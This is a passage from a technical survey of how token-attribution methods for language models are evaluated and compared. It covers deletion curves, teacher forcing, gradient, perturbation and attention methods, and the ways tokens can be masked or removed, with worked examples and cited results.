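Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1. Removing one sentence from the prompt lowers five of them, the digits of a number, to −3.0 and leaves the other 195 unchanged. The length-normalised likelihood is the exponential of the mean log-probability,

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

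and the possible target scores change as follows:

| Target score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −20.0 | −34.5 |
| Joint probability | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Length-normalised likelihood, all 200 tokens | 0.905 | 0.842 |
| Length-normalised likelihood, the five digits only | 0.905 | 0.050 |

The model no longer has the number, and the response has become about two million times less likely. The length-normalised likelihood still falls by only 7%, because 195 unaffected tokens dominate the mean. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the same drop in likelihood would lower the normalised value only from 0.905 to 0.898.

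Rescaling the endpoints removes the direct effect of response length, because the factor $1/n$ cancels and the summed and mean log-probabilities give the same rescaled curve. The curve still depends on how much the *other* tokens lose when the whole prompt is masked. Suppose full masking lowers the log-probability of each of the 195 other tokens by 0.3, because the prompt no longer supplies the topic or the names, and lowers that of the digits no further than removing the crucial sentence does. The other tokens then lose 58.5 in total and the digits 14.5, so removing the crucial sentence takes the rescaled curve from 1 to only 0.80. How the curve falls the rest of the way depends on how soon a ranking reaches the tokens that help the model predict ordinary wording. A low deletion area for a full response is therefore weak evidence that the attribution found the source of the answer.

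Scoring only the answer tokens avoids the dilution, but someone must mark where the answer is, and the score leaves out the prompt's effect on the reasoning. This approach also has a more serious problem with teacher forcing, which I discuss below.

All of these scores depend only on the probability of the stored token. The attribution method ReAGent uses a broader measure. As Pan and colleagues describe it, ReAGent replaces prompt tokens with plausible alternatives and measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves, using the Hellinger distance:

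$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the stored token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one alternative token to another, the stored token's log-probability doesn't change, but the Hellinger distance is 0.71. As a target score, the distance would pick up effects that log-probability misses. It would also count changes among tokens the model didn't generate, and because it has no sign, it cannot distinguish a token that raised the response's probability from one that lowered it.

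### What teacher forcing hides

For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "The magic number for kite is 48213". The model first writes that the passage gives 48213 for kite, reasons for a while, and ends with "The answer is 48213". If we mask the sentence in the prompt and rescore the stored response, the digits become improbable where they first appear, but they may be as probable as before at the end, because the model can copy them from earlier in the response.

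In the dilution example, the likelihood of the five answer digits fell from 0.905 to 0.050. If the reasoning had already stated the number, the likelihood could have stayed at 0.905. The answer would then seem not to depend on the sentence, judging by the answer-only score, although the model would probably never have written that number without the sentence. The score measures the effect of the prompt on the answer *with the reasoning held fixed*, but when a model reasons before it answers, most of the prompt's influence may pass through the reasoning.

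The full-response score doesn't have this fault in the same form. By the chain rule, the summed log-probability is the log-probability that the model would write this response, word for word, from the altered prompt. Deleting the number from the prompt lowers that sum only at the response's first mention of it, however often the response uses the number afterwards. In a long response, this drop is small compared with the combined contribution of the other tokens. One remedy is to score only the tokens where the response first states the number. Another is to mask the later restatements too, but that alters the response as well as the prompt.

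### Regenerating the response

The alternative is to let the model write a new response to each altered prompt and compare it with the original response. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), which introduced the MExGen framework, tested two older models this way, one on news summaries and one on question answering. It plots the drop in three scores as the top-ranked tokens are removed: log-probability; BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their words; and BARTScore, which uses a separate language model to estimate how likely one text is given the other. MExGen can build its attributions from different scores, and the paper tests each version on all three curves. This is a useful check because an attribution built to predict log-probability has an advantage when log-probability is also the test.

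Rezaee and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice. They asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts, and picked out the facts that each attribution method held responsible for a given sentence. The model then wrote one new biography from the selected facts alone and another from the facts left over. The researchers measured how well each new text preserved the original sentence, and subtracted the second result from the first, so a larger gap is better. They used three measures: whether the new text entails the sentence, according to a separate classifier; how similar the closest new sentence is; and the teacher-forced log-likelihood of the original sentence, which needs no new text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gaps include:

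| Attribution | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, fitted to regenerated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI, the researchers' own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| The model's own opinion | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching ranks first of eight methods on log-likelihood but sixth on entailment. This would make sense if log-likelihood depends on the exact wording, which the model often copied from the facts, while entailment depends on the content. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as their gold standard, but they discard the classifier's "neutral" option and keep only "entailed" and "contradicted". This is a weakness because a biography generated without a fact will often omit it, which is the neutral case, and the score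 then depends on which of two poorly fitting labels gets the higher probability. For Llama, the entailment scores after removal all lie between 0.42 and 0.65, roughly as expected if many of them were close to a coin toss.

When the answer is regenerated, the model may also supply a missing fact from its training, as Rezaee and colleagues point out. A small change in probability can flip an early word and alter all the text after it, while a larger change elsewhere may flip nothing. Teacher forcing measures both changes in proportion to their size. Sampling adds noise, although averaging reduces it. Over three random seeds, the standard deviations for these eight methods are 0.013 or less. Leads of about that size still mean little, including LIME's lead on entailment for Llama, where it scores 0.131 and the second-placed method, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the facts, scores 0.120.

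Sampling three 500-token responses at each of a curve's 21 points would take 31,500 successive generation steps, compared with 21 forward passes for teacher forcing. Rezaee and colleagues limit the computation by testing only two altered prompts per attribution.

Shilpika and colleagues offer some evidence that the two approaches agree. They scored prompt tokens by their effect on the log-probability of a fixed response, then replaced each token with likely alternatives and regenerated the response. The higher a token's score, the less often the original response came back. But they used seven short prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they counted only exact matches. It is still unknown whether the agreement holds for long reasoning, where restated facts matter most. For now, teacher forcing is the practical choice for whole curves, and regenerating the response at one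 or two points is a sensible way to check them.

### When the endpoints nearly coincide

Rescaling divides by the difference between the intact and the fully perturbed score. This difference is tiny when the response hardly depends on the removable text, either because the model learned the facts in training or because the stored response supplies most of its own context. If the intact prompt scores 0.905 and the fully perturbed prompt scores 0.895, a shift of 0.002 in the score at one step moves the rescaled curve by 0.2.

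Even with teacher forcing, scores can vary somewhat between runs. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities for identical text can differ from one GPU run to the next, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. They enforce deterministic settings, which slows the computation.

Rezaee and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The constant prevents division by zero, but if the difference between the intact and fully perturbed scores is much smaller than the constant, even the intact prompt gets a rescaled value close to 0, which would look like an excellent attribution on a deletion curve. A negative difference is worse because clipping can hide damage to the response. If the intact prompt scores 0.80 and the fully perturbed one 0.82, a step that lowers the score to 0.78 has a rescaled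 value of 2, which is clipped to 1, the value for no damage. The definitions in *DeltaTrace* and *Tracing the Evidence* set no minimum difference. It would be safer to set one in advance, exclude the inputs that fall below it, and report how many were excluded.

### Forcing the curve to fall

Real curves sometimes rise when another group of tokens goes. *Tracing the Evidence* removes these rises by replacing each point with the lowest value so far:

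$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

Here $f_k$ is the target score after $k$ of the $K$ groups have been deleted or inserted. For insertion, the paper keeps the highest score so far. *DeltaTrace* also uses a running minimum for deletion.

This correction can only lower a deletion area and raise an insertion area, so it never makes an attribution look worse. It helps erratic curves most. For example, with four groups, a rescaled deletion curve of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0 has an area of 0.525. The running minimum changes the 0.7 to 0.3, which lowers the area to 0.425. A steadier ranking with the curve 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an area of 0.50 either way, so it scores better than the erratic one only before the correction. AOPC and the deletion area are also no longer equivalent if only one of them uses corrected values.

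Some of the rises are real effects. Suppose a prompt contains tokens that support the response and tokens that oppose it, and a method with signed scores ranks them perfectly. Removing the supporting tokens first should push the target score below its fully perturbed value, and removing the opposing tokens should then bring it back up. Clipping and the running minimum flatten this part of the curve to zero, so the corrected curve doesn't reflect whether the method ranked the opposing tokens in the right order.

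## How do gradient, perturbation and attention methods score tokens?

Every deletion curve starts from a ranking that some attribution method has produced. These methods can disagree even about a function small enough to check by hand. Suppose an input has three tokens, with $x_i = 1$ if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the output is

$$y = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$$

All three tokens are present, so the output is 1. Either of the first two would be enough on its own, and the third has no effect. The Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks is roughly similar.

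### Redundant and joint evidence

Leave-one-out scores each token by how much the output drops when only that token is removed. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves the other in place, so the output stays at 1. All three tokens score 0, even though the output depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Shapley values come from game theory. They average a token's effect over every order in which we could add the tokens to an empty input:

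$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of tokens that don't include $i$. Three tokens have six possible orders. Adding $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 in the three orders where it comes before $x_2$, so its value is 1/2. The three tokens' values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs.

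Now let the output be $x_1$ AND $x_2$, as when an answer needs two separate facts. Removing either token brings the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives 1, 1 and 0. Adding $x_1$ raises the output only if $x_2$ is already present, which again happens in three of the six orders, so the Shapley values are still 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

The deletion curves for both functions depend mainly on where $x_3$ comes in the order (swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes nothing):

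| Removal order | OR: curve | OR: AOPC | AND: curve | AND: AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 |

For OR, the Shapley ranking puts $x_3$ last and gets the best possible AOPC, 2/3. Leave-one-out has a three-way tie, so its AOPC depends on how the software breaks ties. Breaking them from left to right gives 2/3, and from right to left gives 1/3. Breaking them at random gives 4/9 on average, the same as random scores.

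For AND, both methods rank $x_3$ last and get an AOPC of 1. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ also gets an AOPC of 1, because the output is already 0 after the first removal. An attribution of (1, 0, 0), which misses $x_2$ altogether, would therefore have a perfect deletion score. The insertion area distinguishes these orders, since it is 1/2 if $x_2$ is restored second and 1/6 if it is restored last.

### Gradient methods

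A backward pass works back through the network to compute the derivative of one output number with respect to every number in the input. It usually takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. Each token enters the network as an embedding $e_i$ with thousands of coordinates, so the derivative with respect to $e_i$ is also a vector, which a method must reduce to one score.

Saliency takes the size of the vector. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, try both the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares. Input×Gradient takes the dot product with the embedding, which keeps the sign:

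$$\text{Saliency}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} f \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{Input×Gradient}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

Saliency and Input×Gradient each need one forward and one backward pass. Saliency measures how much a slight change to a token's embedding would change the output. Input×Gradient uses the same gradient to estimate the effect of removing the token by setting its embedding to zero, assuming the model is linear between the original embedding and zero.

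We can test this on the small functions by writing OR as $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ and AND as $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, which resemble the saturating and thresholded units of a neural network. With both tokens present, the sum in OR is 2 and the output has levelled off at 1, so all the gradients are 0 and both methods give 0, 0 and 0. For AND, they give 1, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores match the leave-one-out scores, but each takes only one backward pass to compute.

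Simple gradient explanations are also unreliable in transformers, the network design used by nearly all current language models. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces this mainly to attention heads and LayerNorm, a layer that rescales each vector to a standard size. For example, a layer that divides a vector by its length turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, Input×Gradient gives the two inputs scores of +0.384 and −0.384. These scores always add up to zero because scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the output unchanged. If we treat the length, 5, as a constant, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. Several of the propagation methods below make this change.

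Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced it, uses the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. For coordinate $j$, the score and its usual approximation with $m$ steps are

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{x_j - x'_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_j}$$

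A token's score is the sum over its coordinates. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the OR function rises for the first half and is flat for the second, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/2 each. AND is flat first and then rises, which again gives 1/2 each. These scores match the Shapley values because Integrated Gradients applies the Aumann-Shapley method, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. That method of sharing costs extends the idea behind Shapley values to continuous quantities.

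The scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so comparing their sum with this difference helps check whether $m$ is large enough. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, according to the method's inventors, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the difference. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Huang and Chan use 16 steps to save time and memory, so some of their Integrated Gradients scores may be rough.

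No such check exists for the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution* suggests the zero embedding for text, while Edin and colleagues use the mask token. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that, for images, a zero baseline gives inputs near zero almost no score, whatever their effect. This probably matters less for tokens, because an embedding is rarely close to zero in every coordinate. Arras and colleagues leave the method out of their comparison partly because users cannot tune these settings without known answers. The gradient must also exist along the path. If we write OR as $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient exists nowhere on the path, because the two inputs are equal throughout and the maximum has a kink wherever they are equal. The scores then depend on how the software handles ties.

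DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, but it replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of two changes, $\Delta \text{output} / \Delta \text{input}$, between the baseline and the real input. In the OR function, the sum goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/2 each, as they do for AND. DeepLIFT needs a forward pass on the input, another on the baseline, and one backward pass. This is far fewer passes than Integrated Gradients needs, but it treats each unit as a straight line between two points.

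### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods need only the model's output probabilities. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ about a context divided into sources $s_1, \dots, s_d$, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source as

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $C$ is the whole context. This takes $d+1$ forward passes. Longer contexts mean both more passes and longer ones, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of sources. AttriBoT combines several ways to reduce it:

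- **Caching.** A decoder's internal vectors at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position. When sentence 40 is missing, the computation for the first 39 is the same as before and can come from memory. This halves the work in theory, and the measured speed-up was about 1.6 times.
- **Paragraphs first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and tests sentences only within those. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
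- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's response. On the same dataset, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion one, and a 1-billion model still reached 0.88. The small model can also just pick out candidates for the large one to rescore.

Together these can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, which is about 30 times faster than generating the response. However, Liu and colleagues mainly judge the shortcuts by how well they recover the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so the weakness with redundant evidence remains. It may even get worse, because if two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either changes little, and the first stage may discard both. HotpotQA questions generally need facts from several paragraphs together, rather than from any one of them, so I expect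 the shortcut to do less well on search results that repeat one another.

*Surrogate* methods, such as LIME, avoid the problem because each altered copy of the input lacks many parts at once. They fit a linear model to the outputs for these copies:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{v} \pi(v)\left(f(v) - b - \sum_i w_i v_i\right)^2$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if copy $v$ includes part $i$, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is that part's score. LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite all fit such a model, but they give the copies different importance $\pi(v)$. LIME favours copies close to the original. KernelSHAP chooses $\pi$ so that the fitted weights are the Shapley values if we use every possible copy:

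$$\pi(v) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|v|}\,|v|\,(N-|v|)}$$

where $|v|$ is the number of tokens present. With 20 tokens, a copy that lacks one token counts almost 50,000 times as much as a copy that lacks ten. There are about a million possible copies, so in practice the method takes a sample, and its scores are estimates.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) weights all copies equally. It includes each sentence with probability 1/2 and fits the linear model to the log-odds of the response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear prediction can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. For long responses, $p is so small that the log-odds are almost equal to the log-probability. *ContextCite* also adds a penalty on the size of the linear model's weights (LASSO), which sets most of them to exactly zero. This assumes that only a few sentences matter. When that is true, the method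 needs fewer copies than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

In the Antarctica example two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one. OR is not additive in this way. A linear model fitted to all eight versions of the three-token input, without the log-odds or the penalty, gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which divide the credit sensibly. But the scores don't describe how the tokens combine, because the model predicts outputs of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two relevant tokens, where the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

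Context length probing uses only one of the orders that Shapley values average over. It extends the context leftwards from the output and scores each token by how much adding it changes the target's log-probability. For OR, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, the input nearer the output. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) mentions a warning from the probing method's inventors that a high score means new information, which isn't the same as importance.

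Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, replaces words instead of deleting them. It starts from random scores and repeats a simple update:

1. Pick 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa, here used as a smaller model that fills in blanks.
3. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token.
4. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of every replaced token, and subtract it from the score of every other token.
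5. Stop once the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced.

A fall of 0.6, for example, moves the scores by 1.39 up or down. The scores of all the replaced tokens move together, so it takes many random draws to separate an important word from its neighbours. The algorithm also checks the stopping rule before the first update, so if the target is easy to predict from almost any fragment, the loop may end while the scores are still random. The published algorithm uses only the target's probability, not the Hellinger distance that Pan and colleagues mention.

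Shilpika and colleagues go further and average over everything a missing token could have been. Their score compares the response's log-probability under the real prompt with

$$\log \sum_{v} p(R \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ in place of token } i)\; p(v \mid \text{rest of the prompt})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which is a reason to limit the method to small models and short prompts.

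Value zeroing intervenes inside the network. For each token in turn, it sets the token's *value vector*, the content that other positions can read from it, to zero in one layer and measures how much the vectors at those positions change. Huang and Chan suggest that value zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track probability, because it directly measures the causal effect of zeroing. The OR example shows that this can't be right in general, because zeroing tokens one at a time misses redundant evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a narrower claim about ordinary leave-one-out, that it is the best possible method when the test removes a single source. This follows from the definition, provided the test removes sources in the same way as leave-one-out.

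### Attention and propagation methods

For each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies the value vectors at those positions by their weights and sums the results. The model adds this sum to the vector that the position carries from layer to layer, and a feed-forward block then transforms that vector without using any other position.

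Raw attention uses the attention weights as scores, either from the last layer or averaged over all layers and heads, and takes one forward pass. But a high weight on a tiny value vector contributes little, and by the later layers each position already contains information from many others. The weights also don't depend on which output we want to explain. In a sentiment prompt, they are the same for the probability of "positive" as for that of "negative".

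Attention rollout deals with the mixing between layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information a position carries forward from itself, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{Rollout} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^{(L)}+I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A^{(2)}+I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A^{(1)}+I)$$

The equal split between attention and carried information is an assumption, whatever the two vectors' real sizes.

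ALTI and Information Flow Routes use the vectors themselves. If $z$ is what one token contributes to a position and $y$ is the resulting vector there, Pan and colleagues give the token's proximity as

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\right)$$

Proximity is how much smaller the summed vector would be without a token's contribution, with size measured as the sum of absolute values. Suppose a layer adds (4, 0) from one token and (−1, 1) from another, giving (3, 1), which has size 4. Without the first token the size would be 2, so that token's proximity is 2. Without the second it would still be 4, so the second token's proximity is 0, even though it changed both coordinates. ALTI turns these values into a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices as rollout does, while Information Flow Routes builds a graph and traces it back from the output position. Pan and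 colleagues say that proximity measures how much information flows from a token and is not a direct causal effect.

These scores still explain a vector, not a particular output word. A variant, ALTI-Logit, splits up the chosen word's logit, but as Arras and colleagues explain, it doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' share any further back. DecompX does, by carrying a separate vector for each input token through every layer and into the classifier, with linear approximations for the nonlinear parts. It produces a signed score for each token and label.

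*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), the method Bach and colleagues tested on digits, works in the other direction. It starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

where $R$ is the share of the logit and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. Earlier versions for transformers treated the weights as constants and gave the value vectors all the credit. AttnLRP gives each factor half. This matters if a prompt asks for the magic number for kite. The word "kite" in the question directs attention to the right sentence but doesn't supply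 the digits, so the earlier rule would give it no credit for that.

AttnLRP applies Input×Gradient at the softmax. Arras and colleagues show that the whole method can run as Input×Gradient with a few altered derivatives, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it in that form. The method therefore needs one forward and one backward pass, as *AttnLRP* describes.

The drawback of LRP is that its scores depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For inputs of 0 and 1, OR equals both $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, AttnLRP's rules give them scores of 1/2 and 1/2 under the first formula. Under the second, they give 0 and 0, because the product is zero and the whole output is attributed to the constant 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both formulas. *Revisiting LRP* also objects that existing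 versions of LRP ignore each token's position, so the scores no longer add up as they should.

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. At one layer, the score of token $i$ for the next-token logit $l$ is

$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial l}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\right)$$

where $o$ is the attention output at the last position, $v_i$ is the token's value vector, and $c$ runs over their coordinates. The derivation assumes that the logit is approximately a sum of separate contributions from the layers. If $\lambda_i$ were the real attention weight, $H_i$ would be Input×Gradient applied to the token's contribution inside the layer, with negative scores cut off. But Huang and Chan replace the weights with the underlying similarity scores, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They do this because real attention weights are concentrated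 on a few tokens, and they want to include similar tokens that the head passed over. A token can then score highly even if the head gave it almost no weight, which is hard to defend in a method meant to be faithful. They also choose how many layers to add up, between 1 and 32, by what scores best on their own metric for each dataset and model.

### Families and costs

Several of these methods don't fit neatly into the usual gradient, perturbation and attention groups. Grad-ELLM uses both gradients and attention, AttnLRP divides up the logit but is computed as a modified gradient, and value zeroing perturbs the attention mechanism. Classifications also differ between papers. Zhao and Shan class LRP and DeepLIFT as gradient methods and LIME and SHAP separately as learned explainers, while Edin and colleagues count LIME and KernelSHAP as perturbation methods. For interpreting a deletion curve,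 it is more useful to know whether a method removes tokens one at a time or in combination, and whether it scores them for the same output that the curve tracks.

The passes below are for one output token and an input of $N$ tokens. The times are Huang and Chan's averages for one film review with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 forward | 0.31 |
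| Grad-ELLM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.32 |
| Saliency, Input×Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.95 |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
| Integrated Gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | 6.45 ($m=16$) |
| ReAGent | 1 forward per update, plus RoBERTa | 17.50 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, ContextCite | 1 forward per altered copy | – |
| Leave-one-out | $N+1$ forward | – |
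| Value zeroing | about $N$ forward | 45.20 |

ReAGent's running time depends on a cap of 32 updates, which Huang and Chan set to keep it manageable. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so storing all its attention weights at 16 bits takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens and about 2 terabytes for 32,768.

### Why a long response multiplies the cost

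A decoder computes each response token at a different position, from a longer context than the token before. Most gradient, attention and propagation methods start from one position, so each run explains one token. A 500-token response needs 500 runs, each producing a list of scores. With 16 steps per token, Integrated Gradients would need 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes. Pan and colleagues report that for a 5,000-token response, Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours and Information Flow Routes takes more than 38 minutes. They average the lists for the answer tokens to get a single list for each of these methods.

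Some methods can avoid the repetition. With teacher forcing, one forward pass gives the log-probability of the whole response, so leave-one-out and ContextCite need no more passes for 500 tokens than for one. For Input×Gradient, one backward pass from the summed log-probability gives the same scores as adding up 500 separate lists, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Scores add up the same way for Integrated Gradients, and for AttnLRP if we start from the summed logits, since its rules pass credit back in fixed proportions. Pan and colleagues' 10 hours are thus partly due to working token by token.

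The shortcut fails when a method applies a nonlinear step to each list before combining them, such as taking absolute values, cutting off negative scores or rescaling the list to add up to 1. With saliency, for example, if a prompt token raises the probability of one response token and lowers that of another, its two gradients may cancel in the sum even though each is large. Proximity has the same problem. FlashTrace adds up the vectors of the whole span before measuring proximity, which gives only an approximation.

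## How does the way tokens are removed change the score?

A deletion curve depends on both the token ranking and what replaces each removed token. Computing the curve requires running the model on text that nobody would write, such as a review with half its words masked. If the target score drops, the removed tokens may have been important, or the model may just be reacting to a strange input. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem because the damaged inputs are unlike the training data.

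In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks that they trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

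### High confidence on a few meaningless words

A model can also become more confident in its answer after most of a question is removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one example, a passage explains that Nikola Tesla spent money from John Jacob Astor IV on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left of the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

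This example was typical. The average question about a passage shrank to 2.3 words, and in a task on pairs of sentences, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5. When people answered the shortened questions, their score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. "Did" would get an excellent score on a sufficiency test, so a high target score doesn't guarantee that the remaining tokens contain the evidence a person would need.

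However, Feng and colleagues shortened only the question and left the passage intact. If the model took its answer mostly from the passage, its confidence correctly reflects how little it used the question. They make a similar point about "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", where the passage names the practice grounds of two teams. The model was just as confident without the word "Broncos". A low score for that word accurately describes how the model behaved, even though the model should have needed the word.

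They then fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy barely changed, but the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. These models are older than today's transformers, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### What can stand in for a token

No way of removing a token is neutral. Deleting "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves "The film is bad", an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the probability of "positive" falls. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves the meaning open, but only for a model trained with mask tokens.

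| Replacement | Length and positions | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true deletion) | Text gets shorter and later tokens move up | Ordinary tokens, but broken grammar or a changed meaning |
| Mask token | Unchanged | Familiar to BERT-type models at low rates; many decoders have none |
| Padding token | Unchanged | Normally fills space outside the text, where the model ignores it |
| End-of-sequence token | Unchanged | Familiar as the end of a text, but not as a gap inside one |
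| Zero vector | Unchanged | Normally matches no token in the vocabulary |
| Blocked attention | Unchanged | No strange token, but other positions cannot read the removed one |
| Sampled words | Unchanged if one token replaces one | Usually fluent, but may add new evidence |

BERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in masked words, but decoders are usually trained without a mask token. GPT-2 has neither a mask nor a padding token, so Edin and colleagues replaced removed tokens with its end-of-sequence token. *DeltaTrace* does the same for long responses. An end-of-sequence token is a poor replacement in the middle of a prompt, because the model may treat the earlier text as finished and unrelated to what follows.

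Even BERT-type models are usually pre-trained with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while a removal test masks up to 100% (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*). Fine-tuning on a task without masks can also make the model lose what it learned about them.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing tokens by applying each to random tokens and measuring the loss of accuracy. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same data, true deletion reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention. Sampled words often reduced accuracy by over 10 points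 more than the best method.

Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the input is, which is doubtful for sampled words. If a language model fills the gap in "The film is ___" with "terrible", the sentence is familiar, but the classifier should still change its prediction. Shilpika and colleagues average over the whole vocabulary, which reduces the influence of any single substitute. Soft perturbation removes only part of a token's embedding, but it still has to replace that part with something.

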